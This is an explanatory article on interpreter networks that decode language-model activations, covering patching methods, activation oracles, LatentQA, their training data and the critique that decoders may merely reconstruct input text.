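# Training interpreter networks to decode other networks' activations

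## What an interpreter network is

An interpreter network is a neural network trained to take the internals of another neural network as input and report something about that network. The report can be a single number, a yes or no, or several sentences of English. Researchers call the network under study the subject model or, in many papers, the target model. The work is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. This is hard because engineers don't write a network's rules by hand. They choose a training procedure, which determines what the network computes. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow.

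Some of the first interpreters, around 2020, took a network's weights as input and predicted how accurate the network was. Most recent ones are language models that take in some of another language model's activations and describe them in words.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model given the sentence "The airline lost my suitcase." first splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text and often whole words. If the five words and the full stop are one token each, the model turns these six tokens into six vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that several interpreter studies use as their subject, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Six positions times 32 layers makes 192 activations for this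 sentence, or nearly 800,000 unlabelled numbers.

Layers add to the vector at each position and do not replace it. The running total is the residual stream. At layer $\ell$ it is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention module and $m_\ell$ that of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP works on one position at a time, transforming what is there and often bringing in facts the model learned in training. Applying the formula over and over shows that the residual stream at any layer is the original token vector plus everything that every module so far has written into it.

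Position matters as much as layer, because in this type of language model each activation depends only on the text up to that point. The activation at "lost" can contain information about the airline but not about the suitcase, which comes later. The activation at the full stop can contain information about the whole sentence. Reading activations therefore requires choosing both a position and a layer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their interpreters on activations from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject model.

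Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, about eight billion of them in this Llama model. They stay the same from one input to the next, whereas the model computes new activations each time.

### Five tools

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples to adapt it to a new task or style. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an efficient way to do this that freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on, the adapter. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix $W$, LoRA uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. Two models with different adapters can then share one set of frozen weights. In the set-up that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, the model under inspection and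 the model that interprets it share everything except their adapters.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to activations with known labels. A probe trained on activations from a few thousand complaints and a few thousand friendly messages could classify the suitcase sentence as a complaint. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the activation, but the subject model may not use it. Barez and colleagues list assuming that it does among the standard mistakes in interpreting probe results.

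A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It might represent the activation at "suitcase" as a combination of a luggage feature and a travel feature. The SAE doesn't name its features, so somebody has to work out what each one stands for from the texts on which it is active.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. One common way to compute the vector is to take the average activation on texts that have some trait and subtract the average on texts that lack it. Steering also works as a causal test, since adding a direction that carries the trait should change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

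### What interpreters read, what they put out and how they learn

Strictly, a probe is the smallest possible interpreter network. The idea of a more general interpreter is a few years old. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) criticized probes for handling only the task they were trained on, and fine-tuned a language model to take another model's activations and answer yes-or-no questions about them. "Meta-model" is still a common name for such systems. An ordinary chatbot that labels an SAE's features is not an interpreter network, because it wasn't trained on another network's internals.

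Interpreters differ first in whether they read activations or weights. An activation belongs to one input. An interpreter that reads the activations of the suitcase sentence learns how the subject model handles that sentence, but those activations may show no sign of a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger phrase sets off). Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, call activation-based methods "reactive" for this reason and read the weights, which contain the backdoor whether or not anyone triggers it. Karvonen and colleagues found that activations from harmless prompts can carry traces of what fine-tuning put into a model, including a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, but reading only activations is still a serious limitation when the trigger is unknown.

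*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) identifies two difficulties with learning from weights. Every training example must itself be a trained network, and the same network can be represented by many different sets of weights, because reordering the neurons of a hidden layer (and their outgoing connections to match) leaves its behaviour unchanged. Activations are easier to collect, since running any text through the subject model produces more. A research area nonetheless treats collections of trained weights as data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces its beginnings to networks that predicted a model's performance or retrieved similar models from a library.

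Interpreter networks can output numbers, labels or text. Kabra and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted a network's accuracy from simple statistics of its weights with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They rightly regard this as a much weaker achievement than a structured description of what the network has learned, since an accuracy score does not show which mistakes the network makes. Their own system gives short answers from a fixed list. Karvonen and colleagues train activation oracles, which take activations and any question in English, and answer in free text. Free text can express things that nobody thought to put on a list, but a single sentence can mix true and false claims.

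The training signal measures how good the interpreter's output is, and it comes from known answers, reconstruction or measured behaviour.

An interpreter is trained on cases where the researcher already knows the answer, usually because they built it in. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a different hidden topic. They used all but 100 of these to train a LoRA adapter that makes an altered model name its own topic, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. The adapter is added to the altered model, and the combined model answers the question, so the adapter does not take the weights as input data. Simpler cases work the same way, such as giving an oracle the activations of a movie review and asking whether the review is positive.

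An interpreter network can be trained by reconstruction, without being given answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models: one turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

When an interpreter is trained on measured behaviour, the subject model, or a stand-in for it, determines the correct answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) split web text into 48-token passages. The subject model processed the first 32 tokens, and the interpreter had to predict the last 16 from only a compressed version of the activations at the middle 16. The target was the text that actually followed, which only approximates what the subject model would have written. Training the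 interpreter to match the subject model's own predictions gave similar but slightly worse results. A later stage comes closer to training on the subject model's own behaviour. It uses conversations in which the model had made an assumption about the user, such as their marital status, and keeps only those where its answers to several questions pointed to the same assumption.

| Interpreter | Reads | Puts out | Training signal |
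| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | One activation | A label or number | Known answers |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | Text | Known answers, including the words before or after the activation |
| Predictive concept decoder | Activations, compressed to 16 concepts per token, and a question | Text | The words that follow, then answers checked against behaviour |
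| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | Text | Reconstruction |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Weight changes from fine-tuning | Text | Known answers |
| Weight Oracle | All weights of a toy network and a question | A short answer from a fixed list | Known answers |

### Why train a network for this

Most interpretability tools produce outputs that an analyst must still interpret. An SAE, for example, yields thousands of unlabelled features. Methods that trace circuits, the chains of components behind a behaviour, mostly explain how the model produced one particular token, and Barez and colleagues note that behaviours spread over many tokens remain hard to summarise this way. Anthropic describes the outputs of its own earlier tools as "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret."

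Part of this work is already automated. In the standard pipeline, a general-purpose language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, and a second model tries to predict the feature's activity on new texts from the description alone. A trained interpreter should therefore be compared with an off-the-shelf chatbot that has good tools. Huang and colleagues argue that the chatbot is now the bottleneck, since nobody has specialised it for the job. They point out that the job provides its own supervision, because anyone can check an interpreter's prediction of what a model will do by running the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post about the same research programme, turns this into a general recipe, which is to choose a task that an AI system could do well only by learning something important about a network's internals, train the system on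 it at scale, and then make what it learned extractable by people. The recipe's main appeal is that it offers a clear way to use more compute and data.

There is early evidence that training an interpreter on more datasets helps. Karvonen and colleagues added training datasets one by one, and the full mixture did best in ten of twelve pairings of subject model and test. Training took only about 10 hours on one high-end GPU for an eight-billion-parameter model. The evidence from other studies is less clear. Huang and colleagues found that some of their measures leveled off at around 100 million training tokens. In small experiments by Costarelli and colleagues, an interpreter trained on sentiment alone detected lies with about 75% accuracy, but adding two more datasets lowered that to roughly chance.

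An interpreter that answers questions covers only what somebody asks about, whereas an SAE can in principle surface a feature nobody was looking for. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its summary of the activation oracle work, and adds that an oracle needs several passes through a large network to answer a single question, which takes more computation than producing the activation did. The interpreter is also itself a large neural network that nobody understands.

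### Two doubts about the answers

Suppose an interpreter receives the activation at the full stop of the suitcase sentence and writes, "The user is angry and wants compensation." This description is plausible, and it is faithful if the subject model represents the user that way at that point. But the interpreter could also have recovered the words of the sentence from the activation and drawn the conclusion itself, or guessed, because people who lose suitcases usually want compensation. The output is the same in all three cases, but it gives information about the subject model beyond the text it was processing only in the first case.

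All three possibilities have some evidence behind them. Anthropic's summary gives a hypothetical example of a subject model that has picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report a belief that the subject model does not have. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared interpreters with a baseline that saw only the input text. The baseline did as well or better on a set of feature-extraction questions, so those questions could not show that an interpreter had read the model's internals. In an example of guessing, one NLA explanation claimed that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. That error is easy to catch by checking the transcript, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning would not be. *Building Better Activation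 Oracles* (2026), which is still favorable to the general approach, reports that oracles "still hallucinate frequently", though less often when they receive more activations.

A stricter standard is whether the subject model uses the information described, since a statement can be true of the activation and still describe something the model never uses, as with probes. To test this, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

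The other doubt is whether an interpreter can detect behaviours that were absent from its training. People who audit a model want to find behaviours they cannot name in advance, but the interpreter's training examples have to come from cases that somebody could name. Results so far are mixed. Goel and colleagues' adapter could still name a model's hidden topic when they changed the type of trigger that hid it, scoring 4.66 out of 5, compared with 4.76 for the type used in training. But they found that an adapter trained to name hidden topics was "essentially useless" at summarising news stories that a model had learned in fine-tuning, and the reverse was also true, even though the two tasks seem similar to a person.

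An interpreter's failure to mention a concept is even harder to judge. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can describe it, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. If an auditor asks about a backdoor and gets a bland answer, the model may have no backdoor, or the oracle may be unable to report one.

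## How a language model is made to read activations

Language models take text as input, so a researcher who wants one to describe an activation has to insert the vector into the model's computation. The usual way is to write a prompt that contains a placeholder token, run the model on it, and replace the placeholder's vector with the activation at a chosen layer. The model then finishes the computation and writes its answer. Interpretability researchers call this patching, and they had already used it to find out which activations matter for a model's output. In early 2024, two groups used it to turn activations into sentences without training anything.

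### Patching into an untrained model

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) describes the general procedure. The subject model runs on a source prompt, and the activation $h$ from one layer and position is saved. The same model or a different one then runs on a separate target prompt, with $f(h)$ replacing the vector at a chosen layer and position. The function $f$ can translate between two different models, but in the simplest case it leaves $h$ unchanged. An older method, the logit lens, applies a model's output matrix directly to a mid-layer activation to see which next word it makes most likely. This amounts to patching the activation into the last layer. Patching into an earlier layer lets more of the model process the vector.

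The target prompt determines what the model does with the activation. One example is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the activation is inserted at the question mark. Each item in the prompt is repeated, so the model should continue with a word for what the activation represents. Another example is "The largest city in x", where the activation for "States", taken from a passage about the United States, replaces the one at "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted this as a success if "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. Across twelve tasks of this kind, patching clearly beat a trained probe on six. On naming a company's chief executive, patching scored 48% and the probe 5%. But the scoring favoured patching, which got credit if any choice of target layer produced the right answer, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training the probe.

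Patching a word's activations from successive layers can also show how a model works out what a name refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and patched the activation at the last position of the name. With activations from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it described a royal title, at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 Diana herself, with her dates.

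These results don't show that the activation itself contains the answer. Suppose the activation for "United Kingdom" is patched into an early layer of the largest-city prompt and the model continues with "London". The activation may contain London, or it may contain only the country, with the later layers supplying the city as they would for any prompt about Britain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the computation after the patch can decode the information. The model gets no other information from the source prompt, because the target prompt doesn't include it.

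*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) builds on chat models' ability to repeat or summarise a message without special training. Its simplest prompt is a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message". For their main experiments on Meta's Llama 2 70B, Chen and colleagues repeated the placeholder five times, overwrote all five placeholder vectors at layer 3 with the same activation, and began the model's answer with a promise to summarise the message.

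They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had exhausted the activation. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained the whole statement or only the mountain. So they gave each word $t_i$ of the output a relevancy score:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})$$

The first term is the probability of the word given the words before it and the activation, and the second is its probability without the activation. After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" is likely either way, so its score is near zero. The score is useful for filtering out text that merely continues the model's own words. It can't detect a conclusion that the model draws from the activation, because that conclusion would also disappear without the activation.

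### Why an untrained model reads foreign vectors poorly

Chen and colleagues tested their method on text-based games by asking which of two states an object was in. The method was right 60 to 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing, and was about as accurate as a probe trained on 100 examples. They attribute this success to the residual stream, arguing that because every layer adds to the same running total, layers share a way of representing things, so a vector from one layer should still make sense in another.

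At layer 3, a model has only ever processed vectors that its own first three layers produced from text. A vector taken from the middle of the network and inserted there typically differs in length and direction, and the vectors around it are not the ones that normally accompany it. Barez and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training, and warn that the model may distort or lose the information in the vector.

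If the patch happens at layer 8, the placeholder's original vector also remains in the earlier layers, and words the model writes later can draw on it through attention. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this is why their descriptions of named people and things improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse. Patching at an early layer would avoid most of this contamination, but it makes the mismatch worse for activations from deep in the network.

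Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions about activations, and suspect this was because the models were sensitive to the format of the prompt.

### Fine-tuning the decoder

Training can deal with both the mismatch and the format. It produces an activation decoder, an interpreter that receives activations and writes text. In their meta-model experiments, Costarelli and colleagues took the activations of one token at every fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and inserted them into phi-2, a small Microsoft model, immediately after its embedding layer. They then fine-tuned phi-2 to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations. To get activations with known answers, they used prompts to steer the subject model's state, for example with a conversation in which it had repeatedly made scathing remarks about a film. Before training, phi-2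 scored about 20% on questions that were half yes and half no, where random guessing would score about 50%. The untrained model was therefore probably often not answering yes or no at all, and some of the improvement from fine-tuning must have come from learning the format.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, a paper they first posted in December 2024, dropped the restriction to yes-or-no answers. Their name for the task of answering open questions about activations is LatentQA, and their training method is Latent Interpretation Tuning. The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model. It receives a dummy string of question marks followed by a real question, and the activations replace the vectors at the question marks. A typical input is about 50 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Training adjusts the decoder's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

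$$-\log p_\phi(\text{answer} \mid \text{activations}, \text{question})$$

which is the standard objective for fine-tuning a language model, except that part of the prompt consists of vectors. The subject model stays as it is, and in the decoder only a LoRA adapter of rank 32 changes.

In one example, an instruction tells the subject model to be a pirate, and a user then asks what colour the sky is. The decoder receives only the activations from the user's question and has to predict how the assistant will speak. This is possible because attention has already moved information about the instruction into the positions that follow it.

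Pan and colleagues also tested which layers to read from and write to, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as both subject and decoder. Reading at layer 15 and writing at layer 0 gave the lowest loss on test data, 1.013. Reading at layer 15 and writing at layer 30 raised the loss to 1.269, and reading and writing at layer 0 gave 1.165. They reason that the middle layers contain the richest representations of meaning, and that writing at an early layer gives the decoder the most layers to process them. They accept the mismatch between the two layers because the decoder learns to handle it in training.

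Pan and colleagues tested what training adds by giving the decoder activations for phrases such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and asking for facts like the country's currency. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the decoder answered correctly about 70% of the time, compared with about 32% for untrained patching on the same model. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning makes activations much easier to decode. Their comparison with linear probes is weaker because they took the probe scores from the Patchscopes paper, which used a different model. The ambiguity about London also remains, since a decoder that starts as a copy of Llama can already name Italy's currency and needs only "Italy" from the activation to answer.

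Researchers can also use the decoder to change the subject model. They write a question and the answer they want, such as "How will the model speak?" and "Like a pirate", then use a gradient to calculate how to change the activation so that the decoder is more likely to give that answer. Pan and colleagues use this gradient to train a small adapter on the subject model, so that the model itself changes.

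### The activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on a much broader mixture of tasks. Each oracle is the subject model plus a rank-64 LoRA adapter on all its linear layers. It learned from about a million examples to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts, and predict the words around an activation. During training, the code switches the adapter off to run the subject model and collect activations, then back on to run the oracle, so it doesn't need to store activations on disk.

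The oracle prompt begins with the number of the layer that the activations come from. One placeholder per activation follows, and then the question. For three activations from layer 18 of a model reading a film review, it would be:

`Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?`

The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder the residual stream then contains some vector $h$, which is the oracle's own representation of a question mark in that place. The code adds the activation $v$ to it, scaled to the same length as $h$:

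$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\|h\|$ is the length of $h$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 10)$, then $\|h\| = \sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. Dividing $v$ by its length of 10 gives $(0, 1)$, and multiplying by 5 gives $(0, 5)$. Adding this to $h$ gives $h' = (3, 9)$.

Since the two vectors in the sum have equal length, $h'$ points halfway between the directions of $h$ and $v$ and is at most twice as long as $h$. The length of $v$ has no effect, so $v = (0, 0.01)$ would still give $(3, 9)$. This is useful because activations from different layers and sources differ in length, and the formula puts them all on one scale. However, the oracle loses any information that the length contained.

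### One question about a film review

One training example pairs a fragment of a film review, "contains no wit, only labored gags", with the question "Is this a negative review?" Suppose the subject model is Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers, and that "gags" is a single token. The subject model processes the fragment with the adapter off. At layer 18, halfway through, the code saves the activation at "gags", the last token, and doesn't use the review text after that.

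With the adapter on, the oracle processes a prompt made up of "Layer 18:", one placeholder and the question. After the second layer, the code adds the rescaled activation at the placeholder. In the remaining 34 layers, attention can carry information from the placeholder to the positions in the question, so by the end of the prompt the oracle can use the activation to answer the question. It then outputs a probability for each possible next token. If the activation represents the review as hostile and training has gone well, "Yes" gets most of the probability. Only during training, when the correct answer is known to be "Yes", does the code then adjust the adapter slightly to make that answer more likely.

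As with the suitcase complaint, the answer alone doesn't show whether the oracle has reported the subject model's judgement or its own.

### Why the oracle adds the activation

When Karvonen and colleagues overwrote the placeholder, as Pan and colleagues did, instead of using the seemingly more complicated method of adding to it, the oracle's vectors at the placeholder positions grew during training. At the point of injection, they became about 20 times longer if the injection came after the first layer, and about 100,000 times longer if it came after the second. The growth at the second layer occurred in all three families of open models the researchers tested. The vectors probably grew because overwriting discards whatever the first layers produce at the placeholder, so the loss does little to keep that output at a normal size. Adding keeps the oracle's own vector in the sum, and matching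 the lengths prevents a long activation from swamping it or a short one from having no effect.

On Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the second layer instead of the first lowered training loss by about 10% and raised scores on three tests by 1 to 11%. On the two smaller models, training loss was about the same either way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* hypothesizes that the residual stream changes direction sharply at the very start of the network, and that an activation fits in better once that change is over. It also reports that on Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the token embedding did significantly worse than runs that added to it, though it includes no formal comparison. Making the injected vector somewhat longer than the formula prescribes helped slightly. The paper suggests this is because language models tend to spread their attention fairly evenly over tokens, whereas here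 a single token may have to supply the entire answer.

The case for adding an activation instead of overwriting the existing vector is still practical and unsettled. Karvonen and colleagues built a working oracle from Claude Haiku 3.5 by overwriting the vector at the first layer with an activation scaled to a fixed length and fine-tuning all the weights. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* adds activations without rescaling them, and injects those from layer 18 at the oracle's own layer 18.

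### Which activations to give it

Each training example uses activations from one layer, at 25, 50 or 75% of the subject model's depth. The oracles also did well on classification questions when given activations from layers at 33 and 66%, which were not used in training. They did much worse with layers at 0 and 10%. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to early layers containing less of the relevant information and being unlike the layers in the training data, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. They used the middle layer for their main tests, and it gave better results than the layer at 75% when the task was to uncover a secret.

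An oracle can take one activation or a long run of them, and training includes both, with up to 50 consecutive activations per example. For classification, Karvonen and colleagues took single activations from a random position one to five tokens before the end, because oracles trained on a fixed position generalised badly. In their tests, activations from a whole text usually worked better than a single activation. But in the game of Taboo, where the subject model gives hints about a secret word, a single activation from the start of the model's reply was noticeably better. Karvonen and colleagues recommend the whole sequence as a default, because an auditor who doesn't know the secret has no easy way to find the best position.

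The vector can also be one that no model has computed, such as the difference between two models' activations. To find out what fine-tuning did to a model, Karvonen and colleagues ran the original and the fine-tuned version on the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first ten tokens. This cancels much of the prompt's contribution, so the difference mostly reflects the fine-tuning. They gave the differences to an oracle that had not been trained on any and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" Rescaling matters most here because difference vectors can be much shorter than activations, and the formula brings them up to the usual length. The drawback is that rescaling makes a trivial difference as strong an input as a large one.

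### What the oracle does not receive

The oracle's prompt doesn't include the text the subject model was processing, so the oracle can use the words of the film review only to the extent that it can recover them from the activation.

The oracle also receives nothing from other layers. If the subject model computes something at layer 25, an activation from layer 18 cannot contain the result, although it may contain the information used to compute it. At layer 2, the activation at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" would give an oracle little more than information about Wales.

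From the model it is reading, the oracle receives only what is active at the chosen token. Even the activation at the last token may not contain everything before it, because a language model can use attention to look back at earlier tokens when it needs them. The oracle therefore misses details stored only at earlier positions, as well as knowledge in the weights that this text does not activate.

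Newer oracles drop the layer restriction. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe by Choi and colleagues that patches activations from every layer of the subject model into the corresponding layers of the oracle, a rank-16 adapter on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. Each vector therefore enters the oracle at the layer it came from. This oracle reads up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript at once. But more activations also make it easier to recover the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only one activation in most of their classification examples, since an oracle given a full sequence could solve many of the tasks by reconstructing the words and classifying those.

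## Where the training answers come from, and the shortcut of recovering the input

Fine-tuning a decoder requires a correct answer for every activation in the training set. In image captioning, a person can look at the photograph and write the caption, but nobody can look at an activation's 4,096 numbers and write down what they mean. Researchers therefore derive the answers from something they do know, usually the text that the subject model was processing. Pan and colleagues call their dataset "pseudo-labeled" and acknowledge that without ground truth for activations, their decoder may hallucinate.

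These items show four common ways to borrow an answer:

| Text the subject model processes | Question to the decoder | Expected answer | Source of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?" | What is the model's goal? | To sail the Seven Seas | Another model's reading of the instruction |
| "The city of Paris is in Italy." | Is this statement true? | No | The label in an existing dataset |
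| "The airline lost my suitcase" | Which four tokens came before this activation? | The airline lost my | The text itself |
| A note that the user exercises a few times a month, then a question about calories | How often does the user exercise? | Monthly | The note, checked against the subject model's replies |

### Answers from an instruction

The pirate item comes from the LatentQA dataset. OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model, wrote thousands of instructions, expanded each into a dialogue, and then wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. This produced 4,670 items about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 "extractive" ones, which put some information into the subject model's context and ask about it. Some questions ask what the instruction was, and others ask what follows from it. The answer about sailing the Seven Seas is o1-preview's guess at what a pirate would want. The subject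 model was never told to do this, and it may have adopted only a pirate's way of speaking.

A decoder given the activations for "Be a pirate" could learn to read the instruction's words directly, because the residual stream still contains the original token vectors. Pan and colleagues call this cheating, and to prevent it, they supply only the activations for the user's question in part of their data. They also found that the subject model did not always follow its instructions, which would make the label false, so they made the instructions more emphatic and had a stronger model write some of the replies. The replies then match the labels, but when the activations come from a reply the stronger model wrote, the subject model is processing words that it might never have written itself.

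### Yes-or-no questions and neighbouring words

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on a million examples, of which only 64,000, about 6%, came from this dataset. The rest were 336,000 yes-or-no questions and 600,000 examples of predicting neighbouring text.

The yes-or-no questions come from seven existing datasets, with 48,000 examples from each. They cover true and false statements, factual relations, sentiment, gender, verb tense, names mentioned in a text, and whether one sentence is consistent with another. For instance, the subject model processes "Thousands of protesters have marched through London", and the oracle is asked whether the text mentions London. Most of the datasets contain only correct labels, so Karvonen and colleagues replaced the label with a wrong one in a random half of the examples to create questions whose answer is "No". Claude 3.5 Sonnet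 wrote about 20 phrasings of each question.

These answers are facts about the text or the world, and they don't depend on the subject model. The answer to the Paris question is "No" because Paris is in France. If the subject model were wrong about a more obscure city, the label would still be the true answer, and training would reward the oracle for correcting the subject model's error instead of reporting it.

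Predicting neighbouring text needs no labels, so any text will do and the supply of training examples is practically unlimited. The oracle receives activations from text that is half web pages and half chatbot conversations, and must predict the tokens just before or just after them. If it receives a single activation from "suitcase", the target might be the four tokens before that word. When the oracle predicts later tokens, the target is the real continuation, as it is for predictive concept decoders. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 predicted only earlier tokens.

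Karvonen and colleagues also tried getting training answers from sparse autoencoders. They collected about 45,000 automatically written descriptions of features for roughly $1,000 and turned each into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature that is active on stadium scenes is related to sports. The results were mixed, and they left these questions out of the final training data.

### What a model assumes about its user

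A language model that reads about a trip to the Eiffel Tower may quote an exchange rate against the euro, assuming where the user lives without being told. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to report such assumptions and checked the labels against the subject model's replies.

Choi and colleagues listed 80 attributes of users, each with between 3 and 20 possible values. For each value, language models wrote system prompts that reveal it, such as "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month." They also wrote user questions whose answers should depend on the attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day. The subject model answered each question twice. GPT-4.1-mini then judged from a multiple-choice list which value each answer implied, repeating the judgement with the options in up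 to ten orders. Choi and colleagues averaged these judgements to get what they call the "revealed belief".

An example stays in the dataset only if the most probable value matches the system prompt and is more probable than without that prompt. The second condition is necessary because models have defaults, such as assuming a user is American. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 78,964 examples passed.

These labels are better grounded than the others, because the filter removes an example if the subject model ignores the information. But it keeps only the cases where the model's behaviour agrees with the system prompt, so a reader could still work out every answer from the system prompt alone. It removes the cases where the model gets the user wrong, which would show whether an interpreter is reading the model or just recovering the text.

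Researchers can also get labels by intervening on the subject model and measuring what changes, which makes the answer much harder to find in the input text.

### The argument that a decoder may only be reading the text

Millicent Li and colleagues argue in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that decoders may do well even if all they report about the subject model is the text it was given. Their argument depends on three premises.

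The labels are available from the input text. Someone who read the full text of the examples above could tell that the model had been told to be a pirate, that Paris is not in Italy and that the user exercises monthly. The words before an activation are part of the input, and any language model can make a reasonable guess at the words after it from what came before.

The subject model has to keep information about earlier words to predict later ones, so an activation at the end of a sentence is likely to contain much of the sentence.

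The decoder is a capable language model, so once it has something close to the input text, it can determine on its own whether Paris is in Italy.

If the training answers follow from the text the subject model read, a decoder could do well in training by recovering that text, perhaps without writing it out, and answering from it. This is input reconstruction, and the training objective doesn't penalise it. If the test answers also follow from the text, a high score doesn't show whether the decoder is reconstructing the input or reporting the subject model's own conclusions.

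Pan and colleagues argue that their decoder could not do so well on reading tasks if it were hallucinating. That is a fair reply to the worry that a decoder makes things up, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a decoder that accurately recovers the input text and reasons correctly from it would also hallucinate very little.

### Answering the questions without activations

Li and colleagues first tested decoders on six tasks for which Pan and colleagues had reported about 70% accuracy. In each task, the subject model processes a phrase such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the decoder must give a related fact, here the currency. In the other five, the decoder must name a dish's country, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product, or the constellation that contains a star.

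They trained decoders with Pan and colleagues' code and data on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on Ministral-8B-Instruct, a similarly sized model from Mistral. As a control, they gave the original model the phrase and the question as ordinary text, with no activations. Each method could write up to 20 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in them.

On Llama, the trained decoder and the text-only control both averaged 0.64. On Ministral, the decoder averaged 0.61 and the control 0.68. Patching into an untrained model did much worse, averaging 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral. Pan and colleagues' own comparisons with untrained patching and linear probes could not show that the activations were unnecessary.

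In these experiments the decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, so it should tie with the control whether it reads the subject model's knowledge or uses its own. If a decoder faithfully reported whatever currency the subject model associates with the coin, it would be right about as often as the subject model is when asked directly, which is what the control measures. Li and colleagues expected a decoder to beat the control if the activations gave it privileged information, but that doesn't quite follow here. The experiment is strong evidence that these six tasks are a poor test of decoders, but weak evidence about the decoders themselves.

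### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The control has an advantage over the decoder because it receives the exact text. To find out how much this matters, Li and colleagues trained separate models, called inverters, to rebuild a text from its activations. They trained the inverters on layer 15 activations from 8.8 million passages in a collection of web search results. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to a language model that received no activations.

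With activations from every token, the inverters rebuilt the input almost perfectly. The one for Llama scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the original, even though the test phrases were unlike its training passages. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. The single-activation inverter got sentence structure right but often got details wrong. It changed the date in "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" to one in September, and replaced the stadium Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium.

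The table gives accuracy on Llama for the trained decoder and for two ways of answering from text alone.

| Fact asked for | Trained decoder | Original text | Text rebuilt from all activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Dish's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
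| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

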